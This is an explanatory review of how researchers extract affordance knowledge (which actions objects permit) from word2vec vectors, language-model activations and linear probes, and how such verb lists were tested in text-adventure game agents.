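# Extracting and Probing Affordance Knowledge in Word Embeddings and Language-Model Activations

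## Basic ideas: affordances, word vectors and probes

An affordance is an action that an object or a situation makes possible for someone. A door affords opening and a chair affords sitting, but a sunset does not afford lifting. People learn much of this by handling things. Language systems have learned mostly from text, and researchers have tried to find out how much knowledge of affordances they acquire from it. Researchers have looked for this knowledge in the fixed lists of numbers that some systems store for each word, and in the changing lists of numbers that current language models compute while they process a sentence.

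### Affordances

Anyone familiar with chests knows some lasting properties of a locked wooden chest, such as that it is made of wood and holds things. They also know that people generally open chests, fill them and carry them about. Someone who has just tried the lid knows that this particular chest will not open now. It is possible to have the general knowledge without the current fact, as when a game-playing program keeps typing "open chest" at a locked chest.

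The psychologist James J. Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, defined the affordances of an environment as "what it offers the animal", for good or ill. He had introduced the noun in 1966, and used it for a relation between an animal and its surroundings. A surface affords standing if it is roughly horizontal, flat, large enough and rigid enough for the animal in question, so a pond that supports a water bug will not support a horse. A ledge affords sitting if it is about knee-high, which is lower for a child than for an adult. A hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one. To know what a thing affords, we therefore need to know about the animal's body as well as the thing's size and weight.

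On Gibson's account, what an object affords doesn't depend on what the observer wants. A postbox affords posting letters even to a person with no letter to post. By the same reasoning, a passer-by's lack of interest doesn't change what the chest affords. Locking the chest does, because it then affords opening only to someone with the key. Gibson also gave little weight to names. A stone can serve as a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or a bookend, and people can see what to do with it without first deciding which of these it is.

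Studies of language systems have to start from the names of objects, and they have narrowed the concept of affordance accordingly. In *What can you do with a rock?*, Fulda, Ricks and colleagues (2017) wanted to help programs play text adventure games. They start with a definition close to Gibson's, the actions that are feasible in a given situation. For example, a door can be opened only if nobody has locked it. For their method, though, they count only actions that "seem reasonable", which excludes eating a pencil because it is physically possible but makes no sense. In *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019) ask "what actions do humans take with an object?" For boots, the answers include wearing them, lacing them up and kicking them off. They distinguish affordances from properties, which they define as static characteristics such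 as being edible. To collect affordances, they showed people objects in photographs and asked them to pick, from a list of 504 verbs, the three to five that came to mind first.

Both definitions replace what is possible with what is usual. Standing on a chest to reach a high shelf is an affordance in Gibson's sense, but it probably wouldn't count under either definition. Both also replace the particular animal's body with that of an ordinary human. And a question that pairs only the noun "chest" with the verb "open" gets the same answer whether or not the chest is locked. These simplifications give researchers a question they have some chance of answering from text, since people do write about opening chests.

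### Word vectors

A word embedding, or word vector, is one fixed list of numbers for a word, typically a few hundred entries long. It rests on the idea that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, illustrates this with a textbook table. "Apricot" and "pineapple" both occur near "boil", "large", "sugar" and "water", while "digital" and "information" occur near "arts", "data", "function" and "summarized". If each word's row has a 1 for every neighbour that occurs near it and a 0 for every one that doesn't, the two fruits get identical rows. For a real vocabulary, these rows become very long and consist mostly of zeros.

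The program word2vec produces much shorter lists by learning to predict words instead of counting them. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes its skip-gram version, which Fulda and colleagues used. The program pairs each word in the training text with its context words, which are the words within a few places of it. From the sentence "she opened the chest with a key", for example, it collects pairs such as chest–opened and chest–key. Every word w has a vector v_w, and every context word c has a separate vector v_c. To score a pair, the program computes the dot product v_w · v_c by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) then turns this score into a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the pair came from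 real text.

Training pushes that number up for pairs that did occur and down for pairs that the program makes up by drawing words at random, such as chest–parliament. Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, write the quantity to maximise as:

Σ log σ(v_c · v_w) over the real pairs + Σ log σ(−v_c · v_w) over the random pairs

The random pairs prevent the program from reaching a perfect score by giving all words the same long vector. Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 random words per real pair are useful with small training texts, while 2 to 5 can be enough with large ones. No one tells the program what a chest is or what it is for.

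"Chest" and "box" both appear near "open", "close", "lock" and "carry". For chest–open and box–open to score well, both nouns' vectors need a high dot product with the context vector for "open", and the same is true for the other verbs. Training therefore repeatedly moves the two nouns' vectors in the same directions, and they end up close together. "Sunset" gets few of these updates. This is the main reason to expect word vectors to contain information about affordances.

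This argument is more an intuition than a proof, and Goldberg and Levy themselves called it "very hand-wavy" in 2014. The theory has since become firmer. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains that word vectors of this type come to capture the dominant patterns (the top eigenvectors) of a large table of word pairs. Each entry in the table roughly measures how much more often two words occur together than expected by chance.

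But nouns also occur near words that aren't verbs. "Chest" occurs near "treasure" and "pirate", for example, so similarity between vectors mixes shared use with shared topic. Goldberg and Levy note that word2vec discards many occurrences of very common words before it forms its windows, so the windows reach further across the sentence and the similarities become more topical. "Chest" also has only one vector, which has to represent both the piece of furniture and the part of the body.

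Differences between word vectors can also carry information. Mikolov and colleagues report that "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is closer to "Paris" than to any other word. Fulda and colleagues used the same idea to build their affordance vector, which is an average difference between verb and noun vectors.

### Activations

Current language models use a design called the transformer. The system first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of them; "unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness". It then looks up a starting vector for each token, and a stack of layers updates these vectors one layer after another. Each update can mix in information from other tokens. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "bat", whose vector may start out with features of both sport and animals and lose the animal ones if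 "baseball" came earlier in the text.

The vectors that the layers produce are the model's activations, or hidden states. Each layer produces one per token, so a ten-token sentence in a model with 32 layers yields 320. The word embedding for "chest" is the same in "the locked chest" and "the open chest", but the activations for "chest" differ, so only the activations can encode the chest's current state.

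In a model that generates text from left to right, a token's activation can draw only on that token and the text before it. In "the chest is locked", the activation for "chest" therefore can't reflect that the chest is locked. That information can only be found at "locked" or a later token. Researchers who study activations always have to choose a token and a layer, so a negative result may just mean they chose badly.

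### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to find out whether a few thousand numbers contain a particular fact, such as that a chest is locked, which nobody can tell by looking at them. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the name comes from Alain and Bengio, who fitted linear classifiers to the intermediate layers of neural networks in 2017. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date the boom in such work to 2016–2019, when researchers tested whether they could predict things like syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length from a layer's activations. Keller and Eisenmann note that neuroscientists had been doing essentially the same thing with brain scans.

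To build a probe for openable containers, a researcher could write several hundred sentences about chests, jars and cupboards, and label each one 1 if the container can be opened at that point and 0 if it can't. The model processes the sentences, and the researcher saves the activation h at the chosen token and layer. The probe then computes:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function from word2vec. The probe takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and adds b, and σ converts the result to a probability. With a toy activation h = (2, −1, 0.5), weights w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.3, the sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the probe predicts "can be opened". Training adjusts w and b until p is close to the labels and leaves the language model unchanged.

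A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred examples by luck, so it should be judged on examples it wasn't trained on. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trains a separate probe for each layer, using 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. A random split isn't always enough. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) keeps all the activations from one question on the same side of the split, because activations from a single chain of reasoning strongly resemble each other. Affordance studies can have a similar problem with objects. If sentences about chests appear in both the training and test sets, the probe may only have learned which label goes with "chest". In their photograph data, Forbes and colleagues used 64 kinds of object for training and 16 others for testing.

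Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful classifier could learn the task itself instead of revealing structure already in the activations. One way to check for this is to use a control task with arbitrary labels. However, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* explains that when a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick out. Keller and Eisenmann describe an example in which Bürger and colleagues trained a linear classifier, after some preprocessing, to tell true statements from false ones. It reached 94% accuracy on the activations of layer 12 in Llama-3-8B, a small language model from Meta. In later layers the information was either lost or no longer linearly separable, and the probe cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

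### Micro and macro F1

Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, makes a probe look better than it is when one label is rare. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States*, only 17% of one model's activations carried the positive label on average, so a probe that always answered "no" would have been right about 83% of the time. Affordance labels have a similar imbalance, because most verbs don't go with most nouns.

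Forbes and colleagues report F1 scores instead. F1 combines precision (of the probe's "yes" answers, how many were right?) with recall (of the cases where "yes" was right, how many did the probe find?). If TP is the number of correct "yes" answers, FP the number of wrong ones and FN the number of missed cases, then F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Correct "no" answers don't enter into it. Here is a made-up count for two verbs, one that applies to many of the test objects and one that applies to few:

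| Verb | Correct "yes" (TP) | Wrong "yes" (FP) | Missed (FN) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80/100 = 0.80 |
| climb | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| both pooled | 41 | 11 | 13 | 82/106 = 0.77 |

Macro F1 is the plain average of the scores for the separate verbs, (0.80 + 0.33)/2, or about 0.57, so both verbs count equally. Micro F1 pools the counts before computing a score and comes out at 0.77, because the common verb dominates and hides the near-failure on "climb". Forbes and colleagues found a similar gap when they matched objects with properties using GloVe, another set of fixed word vectors. Their micro F1 was 0.63, but the average over the properties was only 0.47.

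### Reading out, using and representing

A probe's high score on held-out objects shows that the information is available in the activations, but not that the model uses it, a distinction that *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats as well established. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports a large gap between what probes could read from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and what the model answered. The probes identified which capabilities a user's query called for, and got all three of the relevant labels right 94.02% of the time. When the model was asked the same question in a prompt with four worked examples, it got them all right 68.04% of the time. The comparison was not quite even, since the probes were trained on labelled data and the model had only the four examples. Still, for 29.6% of the queries the probe was fully right where the model's own answer was not, and the reverse happened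 for only 3.6%.

We can make three separate claims about a model and the fact that the locked chest won't open. The fact *can be read out* if a probe recovers it from the model's vectors better than a suitable baseline does. It *is used* if changing that part of the activations changes the model's output as predicted, for example from "she looked for the key" to "she lifted the lid". It *is represented* if some internal state has the function of standing for what the chest affords and can be inaccurate about it. Philosophers define this last condition in different ways.

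## Finding verbs for a noun by vector arithmetic

Fulda and colleagues wanted a list of sensible verbs for each object in a text game, so that a program playing the game would not have to try every verb on every object. They found these verbs by adding and subtracting word2vec vectors, without training a probe. The only examples they supplied were fifteen short phrases.

### The affordance vector

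The method extends the analogy arithmetic in which "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" lands near "Paris". It uses a known verb and noun, such as "sing" and "song", to find the verb for another noun, such as "sword". One example pair is enough in principle, but Fulda and colleagues got better results by averaging over several. Their pairs were attack enemy, climb tree, cure disease, drink water, drive car, eat food, give gift, heal wound, open door, paint picture, read book, ride horse, say word, sing song and wear coat.

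For each pair they subtract the noun's vector n_i from the verb's vector v_i. The average of the m differences (here m = 15) is the affordance vector:

a = (1/m) Σ (v_i − n_i)

The method finds verbs for a new noun by adding the vector *a* to the noun's vector *n* and listing the verbs whose vectors are closest to *n* + *a*.

An invented example with two numbers per word shows the steps. Put "song" at (1, 0), "sing" at (2, 2), "water" at (0, 3) and "drink" at (2, 4). The two differences are (1, 2) and (2, 1), so a = (1.5, 1.5). If "bread" is at (1, 3), then bread + a is (2.5, 4.5), and the candidate verbs compare as follows:

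| Verb | Position | Distance from bread | Distance from bread + a |
|---|---|---|---|
| eat | (2.5, 5) | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| drink | (2, 4) | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| sing | (2, 2) | 1.41 | 2.55 |

"Eat" is the closest of the three verbs to the query, although it is the farthest from "bread". If drink–water had been the only example, the query would have been at (3, 4), and the nearest verb would have been "drink", at distance 1.00, with "eat" at 1.12. Averaging over examples can remove this kind of error.

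But the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so the affordance vector is the mean of the fifteen verbs minus the mean of the fifteen nouns, however they are paired. If we wrongly pair "sing" with "water" and "drink" with "song", the differences become (2, −1) and (1, 4), and their average is still (1.5, 1.5). The vector therefore captures how the verbs on the list differ from the nouns on average. The knowledge that people eat bread has to come from the positions "bread" and "eat" already have in the embedding space.

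### What the query returned

Fulda and colleagues compared their verbs for "sword" with two other lists. One came from counting the verbs that occur within a nine-word window of "sword" in Wikipedia, and the other from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts.

| Source | Verbs for "sword" |
|---|---|
| Affordance vector | vanquish, duel, unsheathe, summon, overpower, impale, battle, behead, wield, cloak |
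| Co-occurrence counts | have, make, kill, move, destroy, die, cut, fight, use, be |
| ConceptNet | kill, parry, strike, slash, look cool, harm, fence, thrust, injure, cut |

They judged their own verbs "at least as relevant" as those from the traditional methods, based on what they call subjective examination, with no score or panel of raters. The comparison also makes the arithmetic look a little better than it should. Raw counts favour verbs like "have" and "be" that occur near almost every noun, and a simple correction for frequency would have removed most of them. The ConceptNet list comes from the CapableOf relation, which covers what a sword can do, so it answers a slightly different question.

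The top five verbs for "horse" were gallop, ride, race, horse and outrun. For "king" they were dethrone, disobey, depose, reign and abdicate. The verbs clearly relate to the nouns, but the lists mix actions done to a horse or king, such as ride and depose, with actions the horse or king performs, such as gallop and abdicate. "Sword" adds a third role, because people use a sword to behead someone. The method cannot separate these roles. "Ride" is also weak evidence, because "ride horse" was one of the fifteen examples.

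The query failed outright on "apple". Its top twelve results were apple, package, program, release, sync, buy, outsell, download, install, reinstall, uninstall and reboot. "Eat" works for most foods, but Wikipedia contains more text about the company than the fruit, and the word has a single vector for both meanings.

### Finding things that can be handled

A list of verbs isn't much help if the noun is "sunset". Fulda and colleagues therefore used a second query to choose nouns that a player could push, pull, grasp, carry or transform. It involves no verbs. They subtract the vector for "tree" from the vector for "forest" and take the dot product of each candidate noun o with the result:

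p = o · (forest − tree)

This gives the noun's position along a line that runs from tree-like words to forest-like ones. Suppose "forest" is at (4, 1) and "tree" is at (1, 2), so the difference is (3, −1). "Tree" scores 3 − 2 = 1 and "forest" 12 − 1 = 11. A lamp at (1, 3) scores 0, and a canyon at (5, 2) scores 13. The program picks the noun whose score is closest to that of "tree", so it would try the lamp.

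Fulda and colleagues plotted a set of nouns using this line and a second one, mountain − pebble, as axes. Small objects that a person can handle appeared in one corner of the plot, and large, abstract or background things in the opposite corner. Building − brick also worked reasonably well, but big − small was "utterly ineffective". Fulda and colleagues concluded that the words that define a line should be examples of the two classes rather than descriptions of them.

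They don't explain why, but the way word2vec learns suggests a reason. "Big" and "small" occur before many of the same nouns, so their vectors probably differ little, and mostly in ways unrelated to size. People walk through forests and cut down trees, so "forest" and "tree" appear near different words. The line between them would then measure something other than whether a person can pick a thing up, since nobody picks up a tree. It may instead separate places from the things found in them, which would be nearly as useful to a game player. Later studies of object properties returned to scales built from adjectives.

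### Why the arithmetic gives sensible answers

In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg worked out that the skip-gram version of word2vec compresses a table of co-occurrence statistics.

The derivation is short. Write #(w, c) for the number of times word w occurs with context word c, #(w) and #(c) for their separate totals, and |D| for the number of pairs in the whole text. Training raises the dot product x = v_w · v_c each time the pair occurs, and lowers it each time the program draws the same pair at random. With k random words per real pair, the second event happens about k · #(w) · #(c) / |D| times. The two pressures balance when:

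#(w, c) · σ(−x) = k · #(w) · #(c) / |D| · σ(x)

Because σ(x)/σ(−x) = e^x, this gives:

x = log [ #(w, c) · |D| / (#(w) · #(c)) ] − log k

The first term is the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of the two words, which is the logarithm of the ratio between how often they occur together and how often they would by chance. Suppose a text has a million pairs, of which 1,000 contain the word "chest" and 2,000 contain the context word "open". We would expect 2 chest–open pairs by chance. If there are 40, the ratio is 20 and the PMI is about 3.0. With k = 5, the dot product should settle near 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4.

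This result is exact only if the vectors are long enough to reproduce the whole table. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words, so the table had about 36 billion cells. Vectors of a few hundred numbers can only approximate it. Training gives less weight to errors on rare pairs than to errors on frequent ones.

Adding vectors adds their dot products, so when we add a to the vector n for "sword", the sum's value for each context word is roughly the PMI of "sword", plus the average PMI of the example verbs, minus that of the example nouns. Verbs rarely follow determiners, as Levy and Goldberg point out, so a lowers the value for "the". The example verbs and nouns have little to do with scabbards, so the high value for "scabbard" changes little. A word that seldom follows "the" but often occurs near "scabbard" is likely to be a verb such as "unsheathe".

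On this account, the method returns "unsheathe" for "sword" because the two words occur in similar contexts, not because the text contains "unsheathe the sword". The method can therefore find verbs that never occur next to the noun. The similarity of contexts also explains why "cloak" and "vanquish" are on the list.

### How much the offset adds

The squared distance from n + a to a verb v can be expanded as:

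|n + a − v|² = |n − v|² − 2a · v + a term that is the same for every verb

The query therefore ranks verbs by their distance from the noun, after giving each verb a bonus of 2a · v that does not depend on the noun. In the bread example, "eat" gets a bonus of 22.5, "drink" 18 and "sing" 12, and they would get the same bonuses if the noun were "symphony". Only the distance term depends on the noun. The ranking splits in the same way with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Fulda and colleagues describe a as the distance and direction that encodes affordant behaviour. It would be safer to say that suitable verbs tend to lie near their nouns, and that a helps to pick out the verbs.

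Tests of ordinary word analogies support the same conclusion. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, examined problems such as "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?" The standard method computes debugging − debug + scream and returns the word nearest the result, excluding the three input words. When Linzen allowed them, the nearest word was the last input ("scream" in this example) in 93% of cases and the second ("debugging") in 5%.

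He also tried baselines that ignore or reverse the offset. Returning the nearest neighbour of the last input word solved 70% of the plural problems, such as banana to bananas, and moving in the opposite direction to the offset still solved 45%. Across all 14 types of analogy, in the vectors where the standard method did best, that method averaged 60% and the nearest-neighbour baseline 24%. The standard method beat the baselines in every category, so the offset does contribute something, but a good part of the method's apparent success comes from the right answer already being close to the last input word.

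Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, repeated the test on 98,000 questions covering 40 relations. They again found that the offset was usually too small to move the query away from its starting word, and that accuracy fell as the answer got farther from the inputs. The answer also depended heavily on the example pair. When they tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using ten pairs such as tell–retell and adjust–readjust, only apply–reapply gave the right answer. The others returned words like "marries", "betrothed" and "fiancée".

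*Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) attributes the problem to offsets that are not similar enough from pair to pair for the arithmetic to work. The point n + a is closer to the correct verb v than to the noun n only if a · (v − n) is more than half of |v − n|². When a and v − n are equally long, the angle between them has to be less than 60 degrees. Averaging over many pairs gives a more reliable offset, but disagreement between the pairs shortens it, which leaves n + a close to the noun.

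Both odd answers in Fulda and colleagues' lists fit this pattern. Their search returns only verbs, which should exclude the input noun. But the vectors behind the "horse" list came from text with part-of-speech tags, which allow a separate entry for "horse" as a verb, and that entry ranked fourth. "Apple" was its own best match, although it isn't ordinarily a verb; perhaps the software had mislabelled some of its occurrences. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, a 2025 review, still lists the return of input words and the dependence on closeness among the method's known problems.

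The verb lists can still be useful. A game-playing program needs good verbs, however they were found, and Fulda and colleagues' program did improve in most of the games where it scored at all. But Rogers and colleagues got much higher accuracy from the same vectors by training a classifier to recognise the kind of word wanted and then looking for the closest word of that kind. Unlike the offset method, theirs did just as well when the input words were allowed as answers. *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read* (2015) had already reported a similar result for vector differences. Grouping them without labels captured many grammatical relations but worked less well for relations of meaning. Trained classifiers could recover far more from the same differences, especially when every test pair belonged to one of the known relations.

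### Collecting verb–object pairs

Verb lists can be checked against existing human ratings instead of being judged by eye. *Mining Semantic Affordances of Visual Object Categories* (Chao, Wang and colleagues, 2015) provides such ratings for 20 kinds of object, including bottles, buses and sheep, each paired with 957 verb senses. Five people rated every pair. A typical question was whether it is possible to hunt a car, with "hunt" defined as pursuing for food or sport. Using senses instead of bare verbs separates the meanings of words like "draw", which can mean sketching a thing or taking liquid out of it. About 24% of the pairs averaged "normally yes" or better. Chao and colleagues later extended the labels to 91 kinds of object.

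These ratings are closer to Gibson's concept than the "seem reasonable" standard is, because raters judged whether an action was *possible*. Chao and colleagues then tested how well various methods ranked the accepted verbs at the top of each object's list. The score below is mean average precision, which is 100 if every accepted verb ranks above every rejected one.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 25.2 |
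| Cosine similarity of word2vec vectors | 28.5 |
| Counts of verb–noun pairs linked by grammar | 40.7 |
| Copying the ratings of the most similar object | 53.1 |
| Collaborative filtering | 63.7 |

Word2vec did barely better than chance. Chao and colleagues suspect that its wide context window picks up verbs that merely occur near a noun, whereas the counts include only verbs and nouns that are grammatically connected. However, the two methods also used different data. They trained word2vec on proceedings of the European Parliament, which probably contain little about actions such as washing a sheep, while the counts came from Google's huge collection of books.

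The counts were also wrong for some verb-noun pairs. "Photograph an airplane" scored zero because it never occurred, and "feed a bus" scored well, probably because of phrases about a Twitter feed on bus schedules.

Collaborative filtering, which is also used to predict which films a viewer will like from other viewers' ratings, did best by a wide margin. It predicted all the verbs for one object from people's ratings of the other 19 and a measure of how similar the objects are. It works because vehicles mostly share one set of verbs, animals another and furniture a third. But it uses thousands of human judgments, so its score is little evidence of what a system could learn from text.

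Lam, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mental representations of objects reflect the ways in which we interact*, tested text-based vectors more fairly. They used word2vec vectors trained on 6 billion words and scored them on the extended ratings, counting only verbs with the top rating as correct. Their measure is the average position of the correct verbs in the ranking, where 0.5 is chance and values near 1 mean the correct verbs are at the top. Word2vec similarity scored 0.59.

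Their own method also compresses a PMI table, but a different one. They parsed about 3 billion words of text, and counted a verb and a noun together only when the noun was the verb's object or the subject of a passive. They then reduced the table to 70 dimensions, many of which are easy to interpret. The top verbs on one are close, open, shut, padlock and unlatch. The compressed table reached 0.77, against 0.61 without compression. Compression helps because it fills gaps. If the text mentions people opening and shutting a trunk but never padlocking it, the compressed table still associates "trunk" with "padlock" to some extent.

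These results suggest that the table's contents matter a great deal. Both studies compared nouns with verbs without adding the affordance vector a, so it is unknown how much Fulda and colleagues' query would have improved on 0.59.

### Vectors built from semantic roles

*Affordance Extraction and Inference based on Semantic Role Labeling* (Loureiro and Jorge, 2018) separates the roles that the affordance vector mixes up. Semantic role labelling software marks who did what to whom. In "John drinks red wine slowly", it labels John as the drinker and the wine as what he drinks. Loureiro and Jorge ran it on a billion words of Wikipedia and gave each word a vector with 18,179 entries, one for each combination of verb and role. "Wine" gets a high value for *thing drunk* and "John" gets one for *drinker*, so "horse" can have separate entries for being ridden and for galloping.

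The values are again PMI scores, with negative ones set to zero. Most entries are empty, because even a billion words contain few examples of any particular combination. To fill some of the gaps, Loureiro and Jorge averaged each word's vector with those of similar words, which they found using ordinary embeddings. The method makes the roles explicit, but it still relies on the kind of vector it was meant to improve on.

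To find what one thing can do to another, the program takes the verbs that have a value for the first word as the doer and a value for the second as the thing acted on. It multiplies the two values and sorts the verbs by the result. For doctor and patient, it returns diagnose, prescribe and treat. For newspaper and face, it returns cover, expose and poke. "Poke" is harder to defend than "cover", which is a good answer because someone can shade their face with a newspaper. People rarely write about this use, so it would be hard to find by counting which words occur together.

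Loureiro and Jorge give only four such examples and did not compare the verbs with human judgments of affordances. They instead tested how well their vectors predict people's ratings of word similarity, such as how alike "coffee" and "tea" are. When no embeddings trained on larger collections of text were used, their vectors came first on one of six tests against five other kinds of vector, scoring 0.802 to the runner-up's 0.801.

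## Word-vector affordances in text-game agents

Another way to judge a list of verbs is to give it to a game-playing program and see whether the program scores more points. Fulda and colleagues did this with the verbs from their affordance vector. Later researchers got commands for their programs from other sources, including the ConceptNet database and a language model.

### The action problem

In a text adventure, the game describes a scene and the player types a command such as "open mailbox". The game's parser, which interprets the commands, has a limited vocabulary that players have to discover by trial and error. *Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) puts the vocabulary of *Zork I* at 697 words, which can form more than 200 billion four-word commands. Nearly all of these are nonsense, like "eat troll with egg". Only a tiny fraction are *admissible* in a given scene,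 which means that the parser recognizes the command and the command changes something in the game.

Points are also rare. Suppose a program has to type three particular commands in a row to score its first point, and picks each one at random from 5,000 possibilities. It will need about 125 billion attempts on average. If a filter cuts the list to 200 commands, the average falls to 8 million. But if the filter removes any of the three commands, the program will never score.

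### The 2017 agent

Fulda and colleagues' program learns by a method called Q-learning. It keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for each state s and command a, which estimates how many points the program can expect after typing a in s. Suppose the command earns a reward R and leads to a new state s′. The program then updates the entry as follows:

new Q(s, a) = max [ Q(s, a), R + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

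The inner maximum is the highest entry for the new state, and the discount factor γ makes later points count for less. In ordinary Q-learning, an entry can go up or down. Fulda and colleagues only let it go up, because players can collect many rewards just once per round. Otherwise, the program might unlearn a useful command because it earned nothing the second time.

The program identifies a state by a *hash* of the game's text, a code computed from its characters. Changing one word gives an unrelated code, so nothing the program learns about a scene with a locked chest carries over to the same scene with a locked box. The table contains no information about what words mean. Knowledge of language enters only through the lists of verbs and objects and the software that picks out nouns and adjectives.

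The baseline version combines a verb from the 1,000 most common in Wikipedia with a noun from the game's text. In a scene with ten nouns, that gives about 10,000 possible commands. The affordance version uses the query from the previous section to cut the 1,000 verbs to about 30 for each state. It also uses the forest–tree line to cut the objects to at most 15.

Fulda and colleagues added 17 words to both versions by hand. Eleven were for movement, such as "north" and "up". The other six were "get", "drop", "push", "pull", "open" and "close", which by convention work on most objects in these games.

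### Results on 50 games

The program played each of 50 games for 1,000 rounds of 1,000 steps, and kept its table from one round to the next. Two games ended in errors, and no version scored any points in 32 others. The program scored in all 16 remaining games with the affordance filters, while the baseline scored in 12. The filters improved performance in 12 of the 16 games and reduced it in one.

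| Version | Peak score, as % of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.45 |
| Fewer objects | 4.33 |
| Fewer verbs | 23.40 |
| Fewer objects and verbs | 31.45 |

The peak is the highest score from any round, so it measures how well the program finds points rather than how reliably it collects them. Cutting the number of objects helped only when the verb list was also short, probably because 15 objects and 1,000 verbs still make 15,000 commands, far more than the program could try in a round.

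Fulda and colleagues also compared the verb filter with four alternatives, in shorter runs of 100 rounds:

- 30 verbs drawn at random for each round
- only verbs that ConceptNet lists under CapableOf for the object
- only verbs that occur more than three times within nine words of the noun in Wikipedia
- the full verb list, with a small extra reward for reaching a new state

The affordance filter improved performance in most games. The other three filters tended to remove verbs that the program needed to score. This isn't surprising for ConceptNet, which includes facts such as that a sword can "look cool". Such facts don't help a player who has to pick the sword up.

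Fulda and colleagues found three common problems in the 32 games where the agent scored no points, none of which better verbs would have solved. Some games required commands with a preposition, such as "give dagger to wizard", which the agent could not form. Others gave points only after an unusually complicated series of events. In a third group, the player had to work out what to call an object. One game, for example, describes "something shiny" at the bottom of a lake and requires the command "get shiny object".

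### Where the gain came from

The filtered version's score could have risen just because it tried the hand-picked words more often. Both versions had the same 17 hand-picked words, but these make up about 36% of the filtered version's list of 47 and under 2% of the other version's list of 1,017. The program explores by choosing verbs at random from its list, so the filtered version tried "get", "open" and "north" about twenty times as often when exploring.

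A general verb was also enough for another 2017 program, Golovin. *Text-based Adventures of the Golovin AI Agent* (2017) describes a scene from the game *Detective* in which the player stands in a closet with a gun on the floor. The program's five highest-ranked commands were "get gun", "drop gun", "take gun", "open closet" and "examine gun", and "get gun" worked. Golovin also used words similar to "gun" to find possible actions. These included sharpening the gun, because a knife is also a weapon and people sharpen knives.

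The random filter is a partial check on this explanation. If it kept the hand-picked words, as the design suggests, it also made them a much larger share of the list, but it still did worse than the affordance filter. However, 30 random verbs are a weak baseline, because any particular verb has a 3% chance of being on the list in a given round, and any particular pair has less than a 0.1% chance.

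Swapping the affordance lists between objects, so that the program tried the verbs for "horse" on the sword, would have been a more informative test. As the previous section showed, part of each verb's rank is a bonus that is the same for every noun. If the swapped lists had worked just as well, the gain would have come from a generally good set of verbs rather than from matching verbs to objects. Fulda and colleagues did not run this test, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

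Fulda and colleagues printed some of the commands the program tried when it could use any English verb. Besides "open window" and "climb staircase", these included "decorate glass", "weld glass" and "generate quantity". They call such commands reasonable and "rather inventive". The commands are better than the random program's "discuss glass" and "remain quantity", but the two most useful ones partly reflect the researchers' own choices. "Open" was on the list of hand-picked verbs, and "climb tree" was one of the fifteen example pairs.

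The experiment shows that a filter built from word vectors can make a blind search much more productive, even if the program doesn't understand objects. The program would still have to type "open chest" to find out whether the chest was locked.

### ConceptNet again

In *Challenges for Automated Affordance Extraction via External Knowledge Database*, Gelhausen, Fischer and Peters (2023) returned to ConceptNet despite its failure in 2017. They generated commands from its entries instead of using it to cross verbs off a list, and they replaced the CapableOf relation with two others. ReceivesAction covers what people do to a thing, so the entry that a door can be opened becomes "open door". UsedFor can produce commands with two objects, such as "slice tomato with knife".

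Their program followed a known solution through each game and generated commands for every new scene. They counted how many of these commands were admissible, not how many points the program scored. They used 37 games from Jericho, a collection of games people wrote for human players, and 333 from TextWorld, which generates much simpler ones. Both systems can list the admissible commands for a scene.

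| Games | Commands generated | Admissible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jericho | 12,949 | 52 | 0.4% |
| Jericho, with "take" added | 17,743 | 149 | 0.84% |
| TextWorld | 5,143 | 330 | 6.4% |
| TextWorld, with "take" added | 7,726 | 438 | 5.7% |

On Jericho, this comes to about one usable command for every 24 scenes. Gelhausen and colleagues then added "take" for every object by hand, which produced 97 more admissible commands, nearly twice as many as all of ConceptNet had. Adding "take" helped less in TextWorld because the player starts out carrying many of the objects.

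Fulda and colleagues suspect that ConceptNet's contributors left out whatever seemed too obvious to mention. The ConceptNet entries for "knife" include dividing pills and freeing one's soul, but not picking the knife up. If they are right, the missing knowledge is the kind they had supplied by hand.

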